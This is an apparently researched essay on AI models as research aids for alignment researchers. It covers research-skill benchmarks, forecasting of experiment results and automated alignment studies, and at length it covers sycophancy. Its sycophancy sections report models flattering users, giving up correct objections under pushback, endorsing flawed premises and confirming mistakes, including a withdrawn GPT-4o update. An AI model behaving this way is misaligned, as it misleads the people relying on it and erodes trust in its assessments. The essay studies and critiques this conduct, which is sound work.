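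Suppose the best expert has a certain score at the end of the 40 hours, and a model first reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2, even if its score improves further in the remaining time. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, best expert = 1 (95% interval) |
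|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing, but its final results were only about 14% better. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers varied enormously between them. The 2.30 is also partly indirect, since Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5 and then converted the result into a comparison with humans. Still, the baseline is a high standard, because it is the best of several experts on each task. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

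These scores look very different from those on TASTE, where Opus 5 did no better than chance. The two tests measure different parts of research judgment. In TASTE, the model judges which project is worth doing and gets no feedback, while in *TasteVal* the project is fixed and the model gets a score after almost every step.

### Half the way to the noise floor

*TasteVal* also tests prediction directly. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 of the attempts, some by people and some by models. They showed each model the task, the earlier experiments in an attempt with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then asked it to predict that experiment's score.

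An error of 0.02 is large on some tasks and tiny on others, so they divided each error by the average change in score between consecutive experiments earlier in the same attempt. If scores had changed by an average of 0.04 and the model's prediction was off by 0.02, the scaled error was 0.5. They capped the scaled error at 2 so that a few wild guesses couldn't dominate.

Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. To estimate this noise floor, the team ran 24 experiments nine times each and got an average error of 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between these two figures, with an average error of about 0.41. They may be a little closer to the true noise floor than that suggests, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the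 Coder might implement the same description.

With errors of this size, a model can often predict whether a large change will help, but small changes are much harder to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so it's unclear whether a researcher would be more accurate than the model. Models have improved steadily but fairly slowly on this test. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around 2030.

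### Weaknesses behind the scores

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest attempts, experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake a lucky run for progress. It might make the same mistake when interpreting a researcher's results. She can reduce this risk by first asking how much scores normally vary.

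Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by models. The main component of every one was an existing method, a combination of existing methods or a modification of one. The same was true of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined existing methods and only 8% modified one. Forty hours of computing on a task with a clear score may not reward invention much, so this result doesn't show that people would have been more original.

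The tasks are a bigger limitation. Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones that could be scored quickly and reliably, usually in under ten minutes. In a smaller experiment on four tasks, they hid the scoring method and told models only that a score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human baseline still came from people who had seen the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5 would compare with experts who hadn't seen it either.

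### From benchmark scores to alignment

Three studies tested Opus 4.8 on different kinds of research. In *TasteVal*, it roughly matched the best experts. The other two studies, which are closer to what alignment researchers do, had opposite results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model out of the behaviour, tested each in about 30 minutes and shared the results. In all ten cases, the method with the best score also helped on a benchmark they had never seen.

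For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues don't present this as a fair comparison. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is also inflated by luck. An agent that can try 150 methods hardly needs to predict which will work. The human results show how hard it is to predict what will work without testing it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, but the researchers had published on the problem.

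Forecasts are more valuable when experiments take longer to run. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to show up only in work that lasts for days, where nobody can try hundreds of fixes. They suggest training models to predict which fixes will work so that researchers can save the long experiments for the best candidates.

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers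 then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but they misjudged what their results meant. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, found nothing and gave up. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent's own final review had pointed out the same flaw, but the agent responded to such criticism mostly by adding caveats. In the first project, the agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five.

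Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, but it does not yet report results for newer models such as Opus 5. The set-ups also differed in ways other than the type of question. Even so, Opus 4.8's contrasting results suggest that it benefited a great deal from having a score that showed when it was wrong.

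In a project like the one on personas, forecasting a test's result is easier than knowing whether the test is big enough to settle the question. Even if a model correctly predicts that a small experiment will find nothing, the researcher could still be wrong to abandon the idea.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people struggle to judge the work on some important alignment research tasks, so convincing results may contain errors that neither people nor models notice. If that happens, a forecast can appear correct because it matches a wrong conclusion.

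This limits prediction as a form of practice, but researchers can still practice on many questions. The researcher with the truth probe can forecast its accuracy on negated Polish sentences, or how much that accuracy will change if she uses a later layer, and check her forecast within days. She can't soon check a forecast about whether probes will catch a deceptive system in 2030, and getting good at the first kind of forecast may not make her much better at the second.

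### What a rival prediction adds

A researcher can score her own predictions without a model. A rival prediction could add two things.

A model's prediction can hint at whether a surprise was avoidable. Suppose a researcher expected the probe to lose about three points of accuracy in Polish and it lost fifteen. If the model had predicted twelve, she probably had enough information to do better and should look for what she missed. If the model had also predicted three, the result may have been hard to foresee, or both predictions may have relied on the same mistaken assumption. One experiment is weak evidence, since the model may have been lucky, but a pattern over twenty or thirty would be informative.

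The other is a reason she can test. If the model expected a large drop because of negation, she can check whether the errors are concentrated in negated sentences. If they aren't, the model was right for the wrong reason, and she shouldn't adopt its explanation. This check matters because Mule and colleagues found that a model can forecast well while giving poor explanations.

Before the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment started, twelve of the paper's co-authors predicted the outcome in a survey. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which turned out to be much too pessimistic.

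None of these studies tested whether seeing a model's prediction makes a person better at predicting. Wen and colleagues asked their 25 experts for answers but didn't train them. The experts in *TasteVal* did get feedback from a model, which rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague for the Coder to follow. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten. People can evidently learn quickly from a model's responses, but these experts learned to write clearer instructions, and nobody tested them later without the model.

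When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop a run. It then used computing about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. It also thought more and read more widely, so the predictions may have contributed little to the gain.

In a proper study with people, everyone would predict the same series of experiments and see the results. Half would also see a model's forecast and reasons after committing to their own. The comparison group needs to see the results too, because most of the learning might come from them. Everyone would then take the kind of delayed, unassisted test that Trattner describes.

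## Does the model tell researchers what they want to hear?

A model's opinion of a plan, unlike an experiment's result, may depend on what the researcher hopes to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. Then they asked again with one sentence added, such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". Feedback on the same text often became more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

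Those assistants are long out of date, and newer models vary widely in sycophancy. In a 2026 test of 14 models, the least sycophantic almost never endorsed a claim it should have challenged, while the most sycophantic did so nearly half the time.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers a little higher, the reward model learns this preference, and training then amplifies it.

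Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets using 23 features, such as whether an answer was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

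That sounds too small to matter, but training can magnify it. The best possible trade-off between reward and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gives each answer $y$ a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If people prefer the agreeable answer 56% of the time, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of giving that answer over an equally good but blunter one rise by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving the agreeable one 92% of the time. I.e. a slight lean among raters could become a strong habit, at least if the two answers differ in nothing else. In practice truthful answers earn reward as well, and that pulls the other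 way.

The evidence that optimizing against a reward model amplifies sycophancy is mixed. Some forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback, increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers, some forms decreased. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute.

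*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people preferred agreement even when the user was wrong, and the results were mixed across three preference datasets. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured validation by 23 points, while the raters in the newer dataset slightly favoured pushback. A developer's choice of raters and instructions therefore matters a lot. Even so, a model could learn to agree with users in general from examples where the user was right.

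Using a model to rate answers during training can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 values, once to emphasise each value and once to suppress it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap is small, but it was only 0.3 points after ten steps. The team chose these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and 20 random values had effects in both directions.

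The best-known failure is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively sycophantic (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., *Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025). GPT-4o was then the default model for many ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

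### Praise, retreat, framing and invented faults

Inflated praise is the easiest form of sycophancy to notice, and a researcher can often ignore it. The other forms affect the content of the criticism.

A model may drop a correct objection when a researcher pushes back. Sharma and colleagues asked models factual and mathematical questions, then replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A researcher annoyed by the objection about negated sentences might get a model to withdraw it just by sounding doubtful.

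The model may also accept the researcher's framing. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls this *premise endorsement*, which means building on a flawed assumption instead of examining it. Suppose the researcher asks how many Polish sentences she needs to show that her probe detects truth. A model that replies with a sample size has accepted her assumption that high accuracy would show this. The reply might contain no praise or false statements, so little would alert her to the problem. The models in TASTE made a related mistake when they gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal.

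*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes a rule for identifying sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the answer becomes less reliable as a result. A model that invents faults because a researcher demands harsh criticism fits this rule, even though its answer looks like the opposite of flattery. The assistants that criticised a text more because the user disliked it were behaving in much the same way.

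A model that has stopped flattering may not be any more willing to disagree, because these behaviours may not share one cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they are separate in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared a model's activations when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user, and computed a direction in the activations for each behaviour. In early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was distinct from both throughout.

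Vennemeyer and colleagues then added or subtracted these directions while the model was running. Each change strongly affected the behaviour it targeted and had little effect on the others, and the pattern held in several models. The main experiments used arithmetic and simple facts that the models knew, and did not test whether a model accepts a user's framing or invents faults. Still, they suggest that a developer could remove the gushing tone and leave the false agreement intact. Some students in *Invisible Saboteurs* treated an upbeat tone as a warning that an answer might be wrong. If the two behaviours are separate, a sober tone should give them little reassurance that an answer is right.

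### How often newer models do it

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages, which they wrote in the voices of invented users to tempt a model into agreeing with something it should question. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since overtaken by newer releases. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models close to zero. Because the messages were designed to cause trouble, these rates don't show how often a researcher would meet the problem in ordinary use.

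When the message signalled that the user was not open to disagreement, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. The messages differed in other ways too, but it probably helps if researchers sound as though they want to be corrected.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge the same behaviour differently when it is the user's own. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Seven models commented on each post twice, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. When the post came from the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28% of the critical judgments it had made about the narrator, GPT-5 withheld 41% and a Llama model 46%. The models rarely shifted in the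 other direction.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in the prompts. In the first version the researchers asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions, while in the second they sent only the post. A model may reasonably not give a verdict when it hasn't been asked for one. Someone who asks "What is wrong with this plan?" might see a smaller gap.

None of these tests used research proposals, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of how a model's verdict on a research idea changes with the name attached to it. The closest material in Sharma and colleagues' work is arguments and maths solutions, and the models they tested were from 2023.

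### What it does to the person

*Invisible Saboteurs* tests a task closer to research work. Bo and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates two machine learning programs to debug, each with four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data or an overfitting model. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions, but the researchers instructed one to be sycophantic. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then used these ideas in their questions to the chatbot.

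Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. Students asked questions containing misconceptions about equally often in both conditions and relied on the chatbots about as much. But the sycophantic chatbot confirmed more of their mistakes, and students using it spent longer following bad leads.

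Students' beliefs showed a similar pattern. On quizzes before and after each task, students moved away from their wrong beliefs with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the more sycophantic one. The number of correct beliefs barely differed, so the benefit was mostly in how confident students were about the right things. The second quiz came straight after the task, and nobody checked whether the corrections lasted.

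The experiment exaggerates what an ordinary assistant would do in either direction. The researchers told one chatbot to be sycophantic, and both chatbots benefited indirectly from an answer key that no assistant has in real research. More worryingly, 17 of the 24 students noticed no difference in agreeableness. They rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and some blamed their own questions for the worse results. Correction didn't always work either. One student insisted that his model wasn't overfitting, ignored the chatbot's correct advice, and later marked it down as unreliable.

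People may even prefer agreeable models. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), more than 2,400 participants discussed interpersonal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If researchers react the same way, they will tend to keep using the models that challenge them least.

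For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026), 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot. Their ratings showed that perceived sycophancy had three parts: uncritical agreement, eagerness to please, and excitement. People disliked chatbots that seemed eager to please but liked excited ones, and their reaction to uncritical agreement was ambiguous. This suggests that user complaints would push developers to remove eagerness to please before uncritical agreement, even though uncritical agreement does more harm to a research plan.

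### Breakthroughs that weren't

In the extreme case, a person comes to believe, after long conversations with a model, that they have made a scientific discovery. The *New York Times* reported one such case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, spent three weeks that May discussing a new mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times and kept getting reassurance. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini and got the reply that it was almost certainly not real.

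This happened after OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update, so the rollback hadn't solved the problem. Brooks sensibly asked whether he was fooling himself, but he asked a model whose context was full of the theory and its own earlier praise, so its 50 reassurances were little better evidence than one.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, which eggsyntax posted on LessWrong in September 2025, mainly advises people in this position to take the idea to a fresh conversation with a different model and ask for a critical assessment. A similar approach worked for Brooks, though one case can't show how reliable it is. A professional researcher is less likely to mistake nonsense for mathematics. But Brooks's theory made claims that someone could check, whereas there may be no test that could show a new definition of honesty for AI systems to be wrong. A sycophantic model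 could keep an alignment researcher attached to such a definition for a long time.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

A model that changes its answer after a researcher gives her opinion isn't necessarily flattering her. A researcher who says "I think the probe will work in Polish" may have spent months with the probe, and her opinion is evidence that a good colleague would take into account.

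Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *BASIL* by asking for a probability under three conditions: nobody gives an opinion, an unnamed third party predicts the outcome, or the user predicts it. Suppose a model gives the Polish probe a 40% chance with no opinion, 50% when "another researcher" expects success, and 65% when the user does. The first ten points could be a reasonable response to someone's opinion. The other 15 appeared only because the opinion was the user's, and *BASIL* counts those as sycophancy.

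The comparison could overstate or understate sycophancy. The user may know more than an unnamed stranger, which would justify some of the 15 points. But mentioning only a stranger who expects success may suggest that the user agrees, so some of the ten points could also be sycophancy.

Their other check compares a model's probabilities with each other. Say the model gives the probe a 40% chance of working. It also estimates that a successful pilot in German would have a 60% chance of happening if the probe works in Polish and a 30% chance if it doesn't. After a successful pilot, Bayes' rule gives

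$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

If the model instead gives 80% once the researcher has said what she expects, its answer is well above what its own figures support. But a model that reacts too little to evidence might give 45% without her opinion and 57% with it, in which case flattery, not better reasoning, would have led it to the right number. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy increased errors in most cases where models overreacted to evidence. They tested predictions about conversations and judgments about morals and culture, not science.

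Testing a model with pushback requires a similar control. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that "Are you sure?" tests look just like ordinary robustness tests. A model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user, or it may be so uncertain that it would have answered differently anyway. A researcher can get some idea of which by regenerating the original answer a few times without pushback. She can also push back once with a bad argument and once with a good one, since a useful critic should change its answer only for the good one.

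### Measuring the bias on one's own ideas

The Reddit experiment suggests a test that a researcher can run for herself. She writes up eight ideas and asks a model to score each out of 10. In one version she presents the idea as hers, and in the other she presents the same text as a stranger's. Everything else in the request stays the same, and each score comes from a new conversation. With $s_i$ for the score of idea $i$, the estimated bias is

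$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{own}} - s_i^{\text{stranger}}\right)$$

which is the mean score for her own ideas minus the mean score for the same ideas attributed to a stranger. With invented scores:

| Idea | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as her own | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.50 |
| Presented as a stranger's | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.25 |
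| Difference | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

The bias is 1.25 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error is $0.89/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.31$, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.0. Testing eight ideas is enough to show that this model favours her, but not to estimate the size of the bias precisely.

The model may score strangers' ideas unusually harshly, which would make 6.25 too low. A third version that mentions no author would help check this. If those scores averaged 7.0, the model would be adding 0.5 to the scores for her own ideas and taking 0.75 off the scores for a stranger's.

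A constant bonus wouldn't matter much if she only wanted to rank her own ideas, because adding 1.25 to every score leaves the order unchanged. Losing the distinctions between ideas is worse. Ideas 1 and 7 tie at 8 when they are presented as hers, but idea 7 scores higher when they are presented as a stranger's. Losing objections is worse still, and it can happen without changing the scores. To test for it, she could plant a serious flaw in each plan and count how often the model mentions it when the plan is presented as hers and when it is presented as a stranger's.

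### Which remedies have been tested

*Presenting the idea as someone else's* has the most direct support. In the Reddit experiment, models criticised an unnamed narrator much more readily than the user, although some of that gap may have come from differences in the requests. Nanda's trick of attributing a draft to a friend uses the same principle, but saying that the friend wants brutal honesty adds another cue, so it is probably safer not to mention an author at all.

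*Hiding one's own view* also has some support. Sharma and colleagues found that even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer could reduce an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. In their pilot, Bo and colleagues noticed that the two chatbots behaved much the same when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because the sycophantic one had no belief to agree with. But a plan reveals much of what its author believes, so a researcher can hide her enthusiasm more easily than her assumptions.

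Starting a new session helps only if the model doesn't carry over information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user, as an assistant with a memory feature might. When the profile came right before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points. It rose by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was 2 to 4 points. So opening a new chat with memory on may be worse than continuing the old one.

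Length alone did not increase inappropriate agreement. A long exchange about science and coding slightly reduced it, while a conversation full of personal detail raised it by about 2 points. But the researchers wrote these conversations in advance, and none was about the claim in the final message. A researcher who has spent two hours defending her idea to a model is in a situation closer to Brooks's. She also faces a trade-off, because the notes and old drafts that help a model understand her project also reveal her opinions.

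There seems to be no controlled test of asking a model for both sides. Two of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* already did something like this by always asking chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas. Asking for both sides should make a model less likely to omit objections altogether, but it won't show how much those objections matter, because a model asked for a case against a plan will produce one whether the plan is good or bad.

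*Demanding harshness* doesn't seem to have been properly tested either. If stated dislike makes feedback more negative, a demand for brutality may do the same without making it more accurate. One student reported that changing ChatGPT's settings to put honesty ahead of validation didn't work. There is slightly better evidence for a plain request for the truth. When Sharma and colleagues put such a request at the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the reward model chose fewer sycophantic answers, though still many more than a perfect judge would have. A researcher who prefers the harsh prompt can test it on a plan that she knows is sound, such as one that other groups have since replicated. If the model reports a fatal flaw in that plan too, its harsh verdicts on her own plans are weak evidence that they are flawed.

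## Do researchers who consult the same models come to think alike?

A model that gave every researcher the same honest advice could make them think more alike, even if the advice was good and everyone who followed it did better. Flattery would at least preserve their differences, since each researcher would hear her own view repeated.

### How good advice can leave a group worse off

Suppose ten researchers each choose one of ten directions at random. The chance that nobody picks a given direction is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so on average they cover

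$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 6.5$$

directions. Now suppose all ten consult the same assistant, and it recommends the same direction to each of them. They follow the recommendation half the time and otherwise choose at random as before. Somebody will almost certainly work on the recommended direction, but each researcher now has only a 5% chance of landing on any particular one of the other nine. The group covers about

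$$1 + 9 \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 4.6$$

The recommendation may still be good for each of them. Suppose the recommended direction has a 20% chance of producing something useful and each of the others has a 10% chance. The advice raises the chance that a given researcher is working on something useful from 11% to 15.5%. But if a second person on the same direction adds nothing, the expected number of useful directions the group finds falls from 0.72 to 0.56. For that number to rise instead, the recommended direction would need more than about a 65% chance of producing something useful. Each researcher gets the benefit of the advice but shares the loss with the other nine, so nobody has much reason to stop asking.

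This exaggerates the loss in two ways. Researchers who don't use models also copy each other, so they would cover fewer than 6.5 directions to begin with. A second team on the same problem also often adds something, even if it only finds the first team's mistake. How much variety a real field would lose depends on whether models give everyone the same advice and whether people take it.

### How alike are the models' ideas?

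A single model mostly repeats itself when asked for ideas many times. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that Si and colleagues had the idea generator in their 2024 study produce 4,000 ideas per topic, and about 200 remained after they removed duplicates.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared models with the research community as a whole. For each of 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, they identified a few earlier papers that had probably led to it. They gave the titles and abstracts of each set of earlier papers to nine models and asked each model for one new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and model ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap each idea was meant to fill.

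Only 12.1% of the human ideas mainly connected separate literatures or methods, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. On the machine learning papers alone, the figures were 14% and 59% to 82%. Human ideas more often changed one specific thing. When Chen and colleagues summarized each idea in a sentence, "replace" was the main verb in 9.1% of the human sentences and 0.9% of those from two of the models, while "integrate" was the main verb in 2.4% and 34.2%. For truth probes, a model might propose a framework that unites probing with multilingual training, while a person might replace the sentences that make the probe brittle.

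Comparing one model with thousands of research teams is right if thousands of teams are going to consult that model, although any single person would also look narrow beside that many teams. A more serious worry is that the task encourages connections by giving the model six papers and telling it to find a gap across them, which isn't how researchers usually start. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt with less emphasis on synthesis, and the share of connecting ideas fell from 50% to 45% for one model and rose from 52% to 55% for another. Both models connected more when they were given summaries of the full papers, and also when they were allowed to reason for longer. But all these versions still started from the same bundle of papers.

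Two different models given the same papers also produced ideas that were more similar to each other (similarity 0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). A second model's opinion may therefore be less independent than a researcher expects.

The best-known claim of this kind is about ordinary chat. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions from real users to many models and reported that the answers were very similar, both within one model and across models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined its main results. The original paper's leading example was that requests for a metaphor about time produced only two clusters of answers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that this did not accurately describe the data. They also objected that the baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions,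 since any two answers to the same question will look similar by that standard. Some of the effect survived a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. The objection to the baseline also applies in part to the 0.83, since both models were answering the same request in the same format.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested what makes a model's proposals more varied. They gave six models the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and had each model write sets of 300 proposals. They scored variety by how rarely a proposal shared its problem, motivation, approach or plan with similar proposals in the same set. A score of 100 would mean no sharing at all. One of the fields was automated research, probably the closest of the four to alignment. Papers that people published there in 2026 scored 88, and three of the models scored as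 follows:

| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the field | 13 | 23 | 18 |
| Also a list of popular tasks and methods, with how common each was | 10 | 23 | 22 |
| An assigned topic, and access to earlier proposals | 63 | 74 | 64 |

Assigning topics helped a lot, while telling a model which directions were crowded barely helped. Qwen reached 59 with a topic alone, so access to other proposals probably contributed less than the topic did. No set of proposals reached the human score in any field. There were also more human papers than proposals, which should have made overlaps among the papers easier to find, so the real gap may be wider.

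The first row matches a researcher who asks a model what to work on. Sparring, where she brings her own plan and asks what is wrong with it, is closer to the last row because her plan supplies the topic. Ten researchers with ten different plans should therefore get fairly different replies. Sparring probably narrows the range of work in a field less than asking for ideas does, though Zhong and colleagues tested only proposals that models wrote on their own.

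One result is less reassuring for alignment. When the four newest models chose their own topics, all four repeated themselves most in automated research, the youngest and smallest of the four fields.

### What happens when people see the suggestions

Repetitive suggestions narrow a field only if people adopt them, and an early experiment found that they do when writing fiction. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had people write short stories with no help, with one idea from GPT-4 or with up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but these stories were also more similar to one another. GPT-4 supplied only starting ideas and did not criticise drafts.

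Anderson and colleagues (2024) found much the same for brainstorming. According to Otten's summary in *Assistance Required* (2025), ideas across the group were closer in meaning because the model's suggestions weren't diverse. Here too, people were using the model to produce ideas.

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) came close to the opposite conclusion in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Participants saw AI-written examples before giving their own answers, but never conversed with the model. The examples didn't make individual answers more creative, but the researchers concluded that such examples may make the whole collection of answers more diverse. Perhaps unfamiliar examples add variety when people would otherwise have copied each other, and reduce it when everyone builds on the same suggestion. That would fit both results, but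 neither experiment tested it.

Research differs from writing stories or brainstorming in that people usually come to it with commitments of their own. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists about adopting AI-generated ideas. They were more favourable to ideas that more closely resembled their own, and their previous AI use made no clear difference. This should limit convergence, because people who accept only ideas close to their own will stay about as far apart as they were. They may also reject suggestions that would have broadened their work.

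Experience may not protect people from influence they don't notice. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, points out that experts don't reliably notice when their framing has changed. In one of its examples, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the number they rolled affected their decision. A research plan doesn't reduce to one number, so a researcher may be harder to anchor than a judge, but she would also find the anchoring harder to notice.

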